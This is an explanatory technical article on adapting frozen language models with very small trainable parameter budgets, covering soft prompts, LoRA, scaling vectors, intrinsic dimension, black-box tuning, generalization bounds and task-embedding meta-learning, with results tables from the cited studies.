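# Few-shot transfer with very small trainable parameter budgets in frozen language models

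## What does it mean to adapt a frozen model with a small parameter budget?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each word, or fragment of a word, that could come next or fill a gap. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which number from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions and get their values during pretraining, a long first round of training on general text. The standard way to make a pretrained model good at one task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, is full fine-tuning, which continues training on labelled examples of that task and updates every weight. This produces a complete new copy of the model for every task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) calculate in *LoRA* that one copy of GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI built in 2020, takes up 350 gigabytes, so a hundred tasks need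 about 35 terabytes.

Another way to adapt a pretrained model is to keep its weights fixed and train only a small set of parameters. The pretrained network is then called a frozen model, and the number of parameters trained for each new task is the per-task budget. Published experiments cover budgets from tens of millions of parameters down to one. Small parameter sets take little storage, and many tasks can share one copy of the model. Whether so few parameters are enough to learn a task is a separate question, and it is harder to answer in few-shot learning, where only a handful to a few dozen labelled examples are available.

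### One sentence through a frozen model

*PPT* (Gu, Han and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with the sentence "I like eating apples", whose correct class is Positive. A pretrained language model only produces probabilities for words, so it has no output that stands for Positive. The developer therefore adds "It was ___" and counts "great" in the gap as Positive and "terrible" as Negative. These two words are the label words, and the rule that links each class to its word is the verbalizer.

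The model first converts the text to vectors. In T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, each token (a word or fragment) becomes a list of 4,096 numbers, so a text of n tokens becomes a matrix with n rows and 4,096 columns. Prompt tuning, introduced in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021), adds a soft prompt before these rows. The soft prompt is a set of extra vectors, say 100, that have the same width but correspond to no real words. The enlarged matrix passes through the frozen layers as usual, and the model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary at the gap. If "great" gets a higher probability than "terrible", the verbalizer returns Positive.

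Before training, the soft prompt is arbitrary and the answer may well be wrong. The training procedure works out how the probability of the correct label word would change if each number in the prompt moved slightly, then moves those numbers in the helpful direction and leaves everything else alone. In symbols, it looks for the prompt P that maximises

Σ log p(gap = v(y) | [P; f(x)])

where x is the input sentence, f(x) the sentence with its added words, v(y) the label word for the correct class y, and [P; f(x)] the soft prompt followed by the text. The sum runs over the labelled examples. The computation still goes forwards and backwards through the whole network, so a small budget saves memory more than it saves arithmetic. With Adam, a common training algorithm, every byte of trained parameters needs one more byte for its gradient and two for running averages, as Lialin, Deshpande and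 colleagues (2023) explain in their survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up*.

The developer could have posed the same task as a yes-or-no question, a multiple choice between A and B, or a request for the class name or for free text. In *Differentiable Entailment for Parameter Efficient Few Shot Learning*, Kim and Yang (2023) have the model judge whether the review implies the statement "It was great". A person would see all of these as the same task, but a frozen model has to produce different outputs for each, and the few trained parameters must bring those outputs about. The developer also has to choose how to score the answers. In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) compare only the probabilities of the permitted answers and take the highest. If the model generates text freely instead, it can also fail by writing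 an answer that is not on the list.

### Where the trained numbers sit

A soft prompt adds trainable vectors at the input, while the related method of prefix tuning adds them before the hidden states of every layer. The remaining methods work inside the network. All the models here are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token separately. Both kinds consist mostly of large weight matrices.

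An adapter was originally a small network between those layers. It squeezes a hidden vector h of width d down to r numbers, applies a nonlinear function f, expands the result back to width d and adds it to h:

h ← h + W_up f(W_down h)

The two matrices hold 2dr numbers. The word now covers any small trainable module that a developer adds to a frozen model.

BitFit adds no parameters to the model and trains only its biases, the constants that layers add to their outputs. Biases make up between 0.05% and 0.1% of the parameters in models that have them. Lialin and colleagues point out that Meta's LLaMA models have none, and T5 has them only in one part of its attention.

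Liu and colleagues' method (IA)³ trains scaling vectors, which multiply selected internal signals element by element rather than adding to them as biases do. It uses one vector for the keys and one for the values in attention (the signals that determine which tokens to draw on and what to take from them), and one for the inner feed-forward layer. An encoder layer requires d_k + d_v + d_ff trained numbers, the sum of the three signals' widths. A decoder layer has two attention mechanisms, so it requires 2d_k + 2d_v + d_ff. Every entry in the vectors starts at one, so the model's behavior is initially unchanged.

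LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes a weight matrix indirectly. If W is a frozen matrix with d rows and k columns, the adapted layer uses

W' = W + AB

where A has d rows and r columns, B has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is small. Only A and B train, so the cost is r(d + k) numbers where full fine-tuning would train dk. For a square matrix of width 4,096 and rank 1, that is 8,192 against 16.8 million. One of the two factors starts at zero, so LoRA too begins from the unchanged model. After training, the developer can add AB into W for good, and the model runs at its old speed. An adapter between layers has no such escape: Hu and colleagues measured a slowdown of 20 to 30% on GPT-2 medium for single short inputs.

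LoRA has a minimum size, though, because even at rank 1 it trains d + k numbers for each d × k matrix it adapts. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) puts this minimum at about 3 million for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. One way to train fewer is to reuse LoRA adapters from other tasks and train only the routing weights c₁, …, c_m that mix them: W' = W + c₁A₁B₁ + … + c_mA_mB_m, with every A and B fixed. With twenty adapters and one routing weight each for the whole model, the per-task budget is twenty numbers.

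### Counting the budget

The number of trainable parameters in a soft prompt is its length times the model's embedding width. A prompt of 100 vectors in T5-XXL has 100 × 4,096 = 409,600 parameters, about 0.004% of the model. A prompt of the same length has 100 × 768 = 76,800 in BART-base, the 139-million-parameter model that Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021) adapt in *Exploring Universal Intrinsic Task Subspace via Prompt Tuning*. The BART-base prompt is smaller, but its share of the model is about fifteen times larger, so percentages are a poor way to compare budgets between models.

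| Frozen model | Trained part | Per-task budget | Share of model | Size at 16 bits per number | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion | LoRA of rank 4 on two matrices per layer | about 19 million | 0.01% | about 38 MB | Hu and colleagues |
| T0, 11 billion | scaling vectors | about 1 million | 0.01% | about 2 MB | Liu and colleagues |
| T5-XXL, 11 billion | soft prompt, 100 vectors | 409,600 | 0.004% | 0.8 MB | Gu and colleagues |
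| T5-XXL, 11 billion | soft prompt, 20 vectors | 81,920 | 0.0007% | 0.16 MB | Lester and colleagues |
| BART-base, 139 million | soft prompt, 100 vectors | 76,800 | 0.06% | 0.15 MB | Qin and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 7.6 billion | one vector shared across layers | 13 | 0.0000002% | 26 bytes | Morris and colleagues |

These figures count trained parameters, which can differ greatly from the number of weights changed. Lialin and colleagues tabulate both. A method called Intrinsic SAID trains between 0.001% and 0.1% as many parameters as the model has, then spreads them over the network so that every weight changes. DiffPruning changes only 0.5% of the weights, but it trains twice as many parameters as the model contains to find out which weights to change.

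In-context learning trains no parameters. The developer writes a few solved examples into the input, followed by the new case, and the model continues the pattern. The model must process the examples again for every prediction. Liu and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 with 41 examples needs 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per test case, compared with 1.1 × 10¹² for the T0 model with its scaling vectors. The examples account for a factor of about 40 in this thousandfold gap, and GPT-3's larger size accounts for the rest. Storing intermediate results can avoid most of the extra computation from the examples. The order of the examples also strongly affects the answers.

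### What the budget leaves out

The number of parameters trained for each task can understate how much training the adaptation required. Qin and colleagues adapt BART-base to a new task by training only 250 numbers, whereas an ordinary soft prompt for that model has 76,800. A separate network, the decoder, expands the 250 numbers into a full soft prompt, and the researchers had already trained it on 100 other tasks. Its two layers have 250 × 768 and 768 × 76,800 weights, about 59 million in all. Lialin and colleagues put the total at 78 million parameters, including an encoder used only during that earlier training. This is more than half the size of BART-base.

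Shared parameters are trained on many tasks and then held fixed for a new one. Whether they are worth adding depends on how many tasks will use them. Each new task needs 76,550 fewer stored numbers than it would with an ordinary soft prompt, so on storage alone the decoder becomes worthwhile after roughly 775 tasks. For a single task, it takes up far more space than it saves.

Whether a small budget works at all can also depend on the shared parameters. Kim and Yang trained a soft prompt and a small output layer on RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter model, using 16-shot samples of SST-2, a set of film-review sentences with two classes. Accuracy was 50.1%, about chance, when they started from the plain pretrained model. It rose to 91.1% when they started from a copy that had already undergone full training on entailment data, where the task is to judge whether one sentence implies another.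 The task-specific part was the same both times, so the 41-point gain came from the earlier training.

The number of labelled examples is a third quantity, independent of the other two. Morris and colleagues trained their 13 parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, so their result uses a tiny parameter budget but is not few-shot.

### How few-shot scores mislead

A few-shot experiment draws a small training sample from a larger labelled dataset, adapts the model, and tests it on examples outside the sample. The result can depend heavily on which examples are in the sample. With 32 training examples from SST-2, Gu and colleagues report 70.5% for plain prompt tuning with a spread of 15.5 points, compared with 91.4% and a spread of 0.8 points for full fine-tuning. A result one spread below 70.5% would be 55%, barely above guessing, while one spread above would be 86%, which would look like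 a decent classifier. This is an extreme case. Across 120 tasks with ten runs each, Qin and colleagues found an average standard deviation of 3.25 points for prompt tuning and 2.20 for full fine-tuning, so a two-point lead in a single run is still worthless as evidence. Liu and colleagues draw five samples per dataset and report the median and interquartile range.

A less visible problem comes from the validation set, the labelled examples that researchers keep out of training and use to choose settings such as the learning rate, the prompt wording and when to stop training. A method that trains on 32 examples but whose settings were chosen using thousands more has used thousands of labels. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, call this tuned few-shot learning. They reserve "true few-shot learning" for work in which researchers also choose every setting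 using only the few given examples.

They measured the effect of this difference in two experiments. In the first, language models answered factual questions after seeing five examples, and the researchers selected from up to 16 wordings of each question. They used cross-validation, which holds out one example at a time and scores each wording on it, and a related criterion based on how well a wording compresses the labels. Both methods picked wordings that scored 5 to 7 points below the best one, closing only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best.

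The second experiment used ADAPET, then a leading few-shot method, which fine-tunes a whole model on 32 examples. It tested 16 combinations of two settings. With the best combination, chosen using the large validation set, ADAPET averaged 77.2 on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks. The average across all combinations was 73.9, and cross-validation on the 32 examples picked combinations that averaged 73.0, so choosing at random would have done as well. The drop from 77.2 to 73.0 put ADAPET behind an older method that it had appeared to beat.

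Neither experiment trains a small number of parameters on a frozen model, but there is little reason to expect the problem to be milder there. Liu and colleagues found that the validation score of prompt tuning fluctuated widely during training, so the result can depend heavily on when training stops. Qin and colleagues searched over four learning rates and three batch sizes and evaluated each run up to 100 times, which gives up to 1,200 candidate checkpoints for one task. They ranked these on a validation set no larger than the training set. Using such a small validation set is fair to the few-shot setting, but the scores are noisy, and the top-ranked checkpoint may be there by luck. A large validation set makes selection more reliable but inflates the few-shot result.

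Perez and colleagues recommend counting validation examples as part of the data. By that rule, Gu and colleagues' 32-example experiments use 64 examples, 32 for training and 32 for validation. Liu and colleagues avoid choosing settings per task by applying one fixed set to RAFT, a benchmark of 11 practical tasks with 50 training examples each, no validation set and hidden test labels. They chose those settings through extensive trials on nine other datasets. Perez and colleagues would class this as a separate kind of few-shot learning, one that uses labels from other tasks, and they hold that its scores are not directly comparable with true few-shot scores.

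## How few numbers can describe one task?

A soft prompt or LoRA adapter may have far more trainable parameters than its task requires. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many are required, defined as the smallest number of free parameters with which training reaches a set fraction of full performance. Chunyuan Li and colleagues introduced the measurement in 2018 for networks trained from scratch. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta applied it to pretrained language models and found counts as low as the hundreds. Those counts helped motivate LoRA and several of the smaller methods that followed it.

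### Training along random directions

The measurement treats all D weights of the pretrained model as one long list, θ₀, and keeps that list fixed. A random procedure then generates d directions, each of them also a list of D numbers, and these stay fixed too. Training only decides how far to move along each direction. If the vector z holds those d distances and the matrix P holds the directions, the adapted model has the weights

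θ = θ₀ + Pz

Since z starts at zero, training starts from the pretrained model. Every weight can change, but only in d coordinated patterns, so all the reachable models lie on a d-dimensional slice, or subspace, of the full space of weights. The researcher first fine-tunes the whole model to get a reference score, then trains z with increasing values of d until the score reaches 90% of that reference. If full fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%. The smallest d that meets the target is called d₉₀.

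Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, use a toy case to explain why random directions work at all. A linear model has D weights and a single training example, an input of all ones whose correct output is 1. Any weights that add up to 1 solve the problem, and these solutions form a surface of D − 1 dimensions. Almost any straight line crosses that surface, so one trained number is enough however large D is. Araya and colleagues define intrinsic dimension as the smallest d at which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. For a flat set of solutions with s dimensions, that is D − s. The definition is too strict for practice, because any solution set of limited extent would require all D dimensions. The 90% rule avoids this by accepting near-solutions, which enlarges the set that the plane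 has to meet.

Storing P for RoBERTa-large with d = 1,000 would take 1.42 terabytes. Aghajanyan and colleagues therefore used the Fastfood transform, which computes Pz quickly from a random permutation, random signs and random scales. To keep the adapted model, a developer has to save only z and a random seed.

They also tried a layer-wise variant, structure-aware intrinsic dimension or SAID, in which each layer i has its own trained scale λᵢ:

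θᵢ = θ₀,ᵢ + λᵢ(Pz)ᵢ

In a model with m layers, m of the d trained numbers are scales, one per layer, and the other d − m make up z. Training can then make large changes in the layers that matter for the task and leave others nearly unchanged.

### Counts for pretrained models

Aghajanyan and colleagues measured d₉₀ in detail on MRPC, where the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and QQP, where it judges this for two questions. They trained each model on each dataset at 100 values of d between 10 and 10,000, with four learning rates per value.

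| Pretrained model | MRPC, layer-wise | MRPC, plain | QQP, layer-wise | QQP, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
| BERT-large | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-base | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-large | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

The lowest figure is 207 numbers, which take up less than a kilobyte, for a model with 355 million parameters. These figures are upper estimates, since a better choice of directions might need fewer numbers.

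None of these experiments was few-shot. MRPC has about 3,700 training examples and QQP about 363,000. The same study also used SST-2, which has about 67,000, and Yelp Polarity, which has about 560,000. Even MRPC has more than a hundred times as many examples as a 32-example experiment.

The 90% threshold is also more lenient than it sounds. On MRPC, always giving the more common answer scores 68.4%. *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (Zhang, Liu and Shao, 2023) reports 89.3% for full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base, which would put the threshold at 80.4%. A model at that level has covered only 12 of the 21 points between that baseline and full fine-tuning. Matching full performance can take many more trained parameters. In *Uni-LoRA* (2025), a trained vector with 520,000 entries, projected onto all the LoRA weights of Gemma-7B, performed about as well as ordinary LoRA, which trained nearly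 400 times as many parameters.

To see what pretraining contributes, Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-base from scratch and measured d₉₀ on six datasets after every 10,000 updates. d₉₀ fell steadily during pretraining, although the pretraining data did not include the six datasets. It was lower throughout for easy tasks such as Yelp Polarity than for hard ones such as ANLI, a collection of inference problems that people wrote to make language models fail. Some early checkpoints have no d₉₀, because even full fine-tuning did no better than always giving the most common answer or because training in the subspace was unstable.

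Larger models tended to need fewer numbers to describe a task. However, the models compared, including BERT, T5, BART and XLNet, differed in training data and method as well as size. Aghajanyan and colleagues lacked the resources to pretrain one design at many sizes, which would have been a cleaner experiment. Pretraining method mattered a great deal at around 100 million parameters, where RoBERTa needed fewer numbers than other models of similar size. The evidence for an effect of size is therefore suggestive, and weaker than the evidence for an effect of pretraining, which comes from tracking a single model over time.

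### The count is not a fixed property of the task

Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, trained Gemma-3 4B on the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K and changed only how the solutions in the training data were written. To reach 63% training accuracy, the model needed 1.5 million trained parameters when the solutions were programs for an interpreter to run, 3.9 million when they were brief explanations, and 5.2 billion when they were bare answers. (The last figure exceeds the size of the model because LoRA matrices of full rank hold more numbers than the weights they modify.) When half of the brief explanations led to wrong answers, the count rose to 2.7 billion. Prasad and colleagues varied the size of LoRA adapters rather than using random projections, so these counts are not comparable with the 207 for MRPC. Even so,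 the largest count is more than 3,000 times the smallest for what is nominally one task.

The required d also depends on where training starts. In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026) try to predict d without a long series of training runs. Around a solution, the loss typically rises steeply in a few directions and hardly at all in most others, so a point in a random subspace needs to match the solution closely only in the steep directions. How many dimensions this takes depends on the curvature, the distance from the starting weights to the solution, and whether the path between them runs along steep or flat directions. In artificial problems with the same curvature and distance, changing the direction of the path changed the required d by up to a factor of 37.

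They also fine-tuned bert-tiny, a model with 4.4 million parameters, on 8,000 examples from SST-2. They kept the embeddings fixed, which left 413,314 weights to adapt. Half of the runs reached the target training loss when d was between 0.43% and 0.62% of that total, or roughly 1,800 to 2,600 numbers. The small networks that Cheng and colleagues trained from scratch needed 14 to 32% of their weights. This fits the finding that pretraining lowers the number needed, though the models, data and success criteria all differed.

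### Directions taken from a training run

If the path to the solution matters this much, directions that follow the path should work better than random ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this on BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. They fine-tuned the whole model on a task and saved the weights after every epoch, usually 32 times. For each layer, they used singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which the weights had moved. They then started again from the pretrained model and trained it by changing each layer's weights only along those directions. The scores below are averages over eight GLUE tasks.

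| How the layers could change | RoBERTa-base | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.4 | 82.1 |
| 32 directions per layer from the same task | 84.4 | 81.2 |
| 32 random directions per layer | 71.1 | 72.5 |
| No change | 57.0 | 69.8 |
| 7 directions per layer from the other seven tasks | 75.6 | 76.5 |
| 8 random directions per layer | 60.0 | 70.8 |

With the same number of dimensions, directions taken from training scored 13 points higher than random ones on RoBERTa-base and 9 points higher on BERT-base. However, the experiment doesn't show how to train with a small budget. The embeddings and the final classifier stayed fully trainable in every case, which adds tens of millions of parameters. More importantly, the better directions came from full fine-tuning on the same task with all of its data, so the subspace more or less contained the solution before the second round of training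 began.

The last two rows are a fairer test because Zhang and colleagues left out the target task and built the subspace from one checkpoint of each of the other seven. This closed about 60% of the gap between random directions and full fine-tuning on RoBERTa-base, and about half on BERT-base. On RTE, a small entailment dataset, BERT-base scored higher with this subspace (75.2) than with full fine-tuning (66.9), probably because the seven source tasks included MNLI, a much larger entailment dataset. Useful directions therefore carry over between tasks, and do so best when the tasks are similar. Qin and colleagues applied the same idea to prompts to reach their 250-number budget.

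### Five hundred numbers and sixteen examples per class

Random subspaces have had a real few-shot test in Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*. Their concern was a model behind an interface that accepts prompt vectors and returns output scores but no gradients. Without gradients, an optimiser has to try out candidate prompts and compare the results, which is hopeless for the 51,200 numbers of a 50-vector prompt in RoBERTa-large. So they fixed a starting prompt p₀ and a random matrix A, and searched only over a vector z with 500 entries:

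p = p₀ + Az

The search method, CMA-ES, draws 20 candidates for z from a bell-shaped distribution, computes the loss of each on the training examples, and then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the better ones. The limit of 8,000 model calls allows 400 of these rounds. The training set had 16 examples per class, as did the validation set used for model selection.

On SST-2, black-box tuning reached 89.6% accuracy, against 68.2% for ordinary prompt tuning and 85.4% for full fine-tuning. It averaged 73.0 over seven datasets, above prompt tuning (63.5) but below full fine-tuning (78.9). Its headline average of 83.9, which beat full fine-tuning, required the three sentence-pair tasks to share a p₀ that Sun and colleagues had already trained on MNLI, a large labelled dataset from another task.

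Sun and colleagues suspect that gradient descent overfits the few examples and that their search does not. Their main comparison cannot settle this, because prompt tuning also had a hundred times as many free numbers. Their tests of other subspace sizes, with 64 examples per class, suggest that size plays some part. The best of four sizes was 200 dimensions on SST-2 and 500 on AG's News, a topic classification task. A subspace of 100 dimensions tended to miss good prompts, and one of 1,000 tended to generalise worse. Drawing the entries of A from a uniform distribution worked well, while the usual normal distribution worked poorly.

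Searching without gradients is easier still when only a few numbers are trained. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tuned one to eight coefficients in a random subspace of models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using the same parameterisation as Morris and colleagues' 13-number result. They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next candidate. With up to four coefficients, this matched or beat gradient-based reinforcement learning in most comparisons on mathematics problems, using about 30% of the computation. The training sets contained thousands of problems, so this was not few-shot either.

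### Does a small count explain generalisation?

One appealing argument is that small parameter budgets should suit small datasets. A model with few trainable parameters has little room to memorise its training examples, so if it fits them, it has presumably learned something that carries over to new cases. Statistical learning theory makes this argument precise enough to check how far it holds.

Suppose the trained part takes up B bits. There are then at most 2^B different adapted models that training could produce. For any one of them, chosen in advance, the probability that its true error exceeds its error on n independent examples by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). The probability that this happens to even one of the 2^B models is at most 2^B times as large. Setting that product equal to δ and solving for ε gives a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

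test error − training error ≤ √((B ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

This is a special case of a bound from *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023). The table applies it with δ = 0.05 and 16 bits per trained number.

| Trained numbers | Examples | Largest gap the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 13, as in Morris and colleagues | 7,500 | 10 points |
| 774, RoBERTa-large on QQP | 363,000 | 11 points |
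| 207, RoBERTa-large on MRPC | 3,700 | 56 points |
| 0 | 32 | 22 points |
| 1 | 32 | 47 points |
| 13 | 32 | over 100 points |
| 500, black-box tuning on SST-2 | 32 | over 100 points |

With 13 trained numbers (208 bits) and 7,500 examples, the bound guarantees that test accuracy is at most about 10 points below training accuracy. The bound is about as tight for QQP. It is too loose to be useful for MRPC, where it allows a gap of 56 points, so a model could score perfectly in training and worse than chance in testing.

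With 32 examples, the bound can guarantee very little. Even a model with no trained numbers has an uncertainty of 22 points, because 32 examples are a small sample for measuring accuracy. To guarantee accuracy to within 30 points, the trained numbers can hold only about 4 bits in total. That is enough to record which of 16 prompt wordings did best, but only a quarter of the size of a single 16-bit number. Black-box tuning trains 500 numbers, and even if each were stored as a single bit, the bound would still be too loose to be useful.

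The guarantee assumes that the examples are independent draws from the same source as the test cases, and that the error on each has a fixed range, such as 0 for right and 1 for wrong. The set of 2^B possible models must also be fixed before anyone looks at the labels. This includes the pretrained weights, the random seed, the template and the label words, so a developer who tries 16 templates on the same examples has to add 4 bits to B. The pretrained model must not have seen the labelled examples either. Because the bound covers the worst case, a model can still do well when the guarantee is useless, as black-box tuning did when it reached 89.6% on SST-2.

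Aghajanyan and colleagues derive a similar bound, in which the gap between training and test performance grows with √(d/n). They also report that, as pretraining went on, checkpoints with lower counts had better test scores and smaller gaps. But better pretraining could cause both the low count and the good score. Their bound leaves out constants that matter at 32 examples and applies only to models trained inside the subspace.

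Lotfi and colleagues' general version of the bound, which replaces B ln 2 with ln(1/P), suggests a better explanation. Here P is the probability assigned to the final model before seeing the examples. A 30-point guarantee from 32 examples requires P to be about one in sixteen. Spreading the probability evenly over all settings of 500 numbers, or even of one, makes P far too small. 32 examples can therefore be enough only if something has singled out a small group of good solutions beforehand.

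Sun and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On SST-2, the untrained model with its template and label words already scored 79.8%, so training on the 32 examples had to add only the last ten points. On SNLI, an entailment task with three classes, the untrained model scored 31.1%, about the level of guessing. Training 500 numbers raised this to 46.6% from a random starting prompt and to 83.8% from the MNLI prompt. Both runs used the same number of trained parameters and examples, so the 37-point difference came from where in the space of prompts the search took place.

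## Can a model learn a new task by tuning only a task embedding?

If 32 examples are enough only when something has already narrowed the choice of solutions, a developer can design the earlier training to do that narrowing. The idea is to train one model on many tasks and give it an extra input vector, the task embedding, that determines which task it performs. For a new task, the developer freezes the shared weights and searches only for a suitable vector. This looks like prompt tuning with a soft prompt of length one, but an ordinary pretrained model has had no practice with such a vector, whereas here the shared weights have learned to depend on it. (Routing weights can play a similar role.)

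*Few-shot Sequence Learning with Transformers* (Logeswaran, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses a training method called TAM (transformer trained with alternating minimisation) to test whether a model can learn a new task by tuning only a task embedding.

### Training the shared weights around the embedding

Their classifier is a transformer with four layers and a width of 128. The task embedding z, also 128 numbers, takes the place of the special token that normally opens the input, and a shared output layer turns the final hidden vector at that position into class probabilities. With θ for the shared weights, the loss on a set of labelled examples is

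L(z, θ) = −Σ log p(y | x, z; θ)

Training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a training task and a few hundred of its examples, and set z to zero.
2. Take one gradient step on z alone: z ← z − α∇_z L(z, θ).
3. Compute the gradient for the shared weights at this z and add it to a running total, leaving θ unchanged for now.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling, up to 25 times. Then apply the total to θ and draw another task.

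For a new task, the method tunes only the task embedding z, starting from zero and taking a few gradient steps on the available examples. Training also resets z each time, so the shared weights θ have to work with whatever vector a short search can find. Logeswaran and colleagues first considered updating θ only at the final z, but summing the gradients for θ over the course of the search worked better. They suspect that this trains θ to make the search easier.

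MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017, also trains a model so that a few gradient steps can adapt it, but those steps change every weight. CAVIA, from *Fast Context Adaptation via Meta-Learning* (2018), restricts them to a small set of context parameters φ, which resemble TAM's embedding. It trains the shared weights differently, though. The inner step on a task's training examples gives

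φ = φ₀ − α∇_φ L(φ₀, θ)

CAVIA then adjusts θ to reduce L′, the loss of the adapted model on other examples from the same task. Since φ depends on θ, the gradient has two terms:

dL′/dθ = ∂L′/∂θ − α (∂²L/∂θ∂φ)(∂L′/∂φ)

The second term measures how a change in the shared weights would alter the outcome of the inner step. Computing it requires second derivatives and, when there are several inner steps, backpropagation through all of them. MAML requires the same computation. TAM drops the second term and treats each intermediate z as a constant, which makes long searches practical. Logeswaran and colleagues ran up to 25 inner steps with TAM, but their hardware could not handle more than ten with CAVIA.

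### Results on synthetic tasks

The classification tasks are artificial, and each applies three operations to a sequence of five small integers. For example, one task doubles every number, keeps only the results below 5 and counts them, so the input 1, 4, 2, 0, 7 gives 3. A task's four most common outputs become its classes, so random guessing scores 25%. Logeswaran and colleagues trained on 500 tasks with 500 labelled examples each, and tested on 64 other tasks.

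| Method | What adapts to the new task | 1 example | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAM | task embedding, 128 numbers | 40.5 | 75.5 | 89.5 | 94.5 |
| CAVIA | context parameters | 43.0 | 78.0 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| MAML | all weights | 39.6 | 63.4 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Multitask training, then fine-tuning | all weights | 38.8 | 66.0 | 77.5 | 87.5 |
| SNAIL | nothing; examples go into the input | 43.0 | 44.0 | 68.3 | 67.5 |

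The example counts are totals for the task, so a single example can show only one of the four classes, and every method does poorly with it. TAM is the most accurate with ten or more examples, while CAVIA, its closest competitor, does slightly better with one or five. CAVIA took three hours to train, compared with two for TAM, and their accuracies averaged over the four example counts were nearly equal (74.8% and 75.0%). Earlier work on MAML and CAVIA found that similar shortcuts without second derivatives did worse, so TAM's version may work because of its long inner search.

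The multitask model had the same architecture as TAM and also used task embeddings, but ordinary training updated all its parameters together. It scored 7 to 12 points lower than TAM with five or more examples. The models differ in how the shared weights were trained and in how many parameters adapt afterwards, and either difference could explain the gap.

TAM also did well when the output was a transformed sequence instead of a class. Perplexity measures performance here. It is roughly the number of equally likely options left at each output position, so a perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 12. With 20 examples, TAM reached 1.15, CAVIA 1.53 and the multitask model 2.91. With one example, however, TAM scored 8.47, far worse than SNAIL's 2.48.

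Logeswaran and colleagues tested whether the embedding's position matters by putting the task-specific parameters elsewhere in the network. Training adapters in every layer gave 75%, 88% and 94% with 5, 10 and 20 examples, practically the same as training the single input vector. Training the scales and biases of the normalisation layers gave 64%, 78% and 88%. A standard transformer of this size has about 2,000 of these, so this option did worse despite a budget about sixteen times larger.

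These results show that 128 numbers can be enough to specify a new task to a model trained for this kind of adaptation, but not that the same would work in a frozen language model. The network had no pretraining on text and, if its layers have the usual proportions, has fewer than a million weights. It had already been trained on 250,000 labelled examples before it was adapted to a new task with 20 examples. The 64 test tasks were new combinations but came from the same random generator as the training tasks.

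In a second experiment, every test task contained exactly one operation that had appeared in no training task, such as addition when training had included only the other arithmetic operations. TAM scored 72.5%, 81.5% and 89.8% with 5, 10 and 20 examples. The 20-example score was about 5 points lower than in the first experiment, even though the model had trained on ten times as many tasks. Performance fell more on sequence transformation, where perplexity with 20 examples rose from 1.15 to 2.42. The two experiments used different test tasks, so these comparisons are approximate.

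In another version, the model was given embeddings for the two familiar operations and had to find a vector only for the third. With one example, this raised accuracy from 45.3% to 63.0%. With 20 examples it made no real difference (88.5%), and a multitask model with the same information did equally well. The shift from the training tasks is still mild, because two of the three operations were familiar and the inputs, the classes and the way of combining operations had not changed.

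### Latent skill vectors for text generation

*Modelling Latent Skills for Multitask Language Generation* (Cao and Yogatama, 2020) applied a similar idea to real text, training an encoder-decoder transformer from scratch on summarisation, question answering, paraphrasing and dialogue. The model attaches a "skill" vector of 64 numbers to the embedding of every word. During training, a second network estimates this vector from an input and its correct output. A penalty keeps the vectors from each dataset close to that dataset's own Gaussian distribution. One extra distribution, fitted to a random tenth of all training examples, represents unseen datasets.

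Cao and Yogatama adapt to a new dataset by starting from the second network's estimate for each example, improving it by gradient descent with all weights fixed, and averaging the resulting vectors. They held three datasets out of training: summaries of *New York Times* articles (NYT), questions about news articles (NewsQA), and summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR). The scores are ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference text.

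| Dataset | Unadapted | Trained part | 5 examples | 50 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYT | 29.04 | 64 numbers | 32.35 | 32.64 | 32.67 |
| NYT | 29.04 | all weights | 29.36 | 31.59 | 33.55 |
| NewsQA | 32.44 | 64 numbers | 32.59 | 33.00 | 33.10 |
| NewsQA | 32.44 | all weights | 32.98 | 33.94 | 33.52 |
| TL;DR | 11.38 | 64 numbers | 10.71 | 10.94 | 11.00 |
| TL;DR | 11.38 | all weights | 11.15 | 10.71 | 10.32 |

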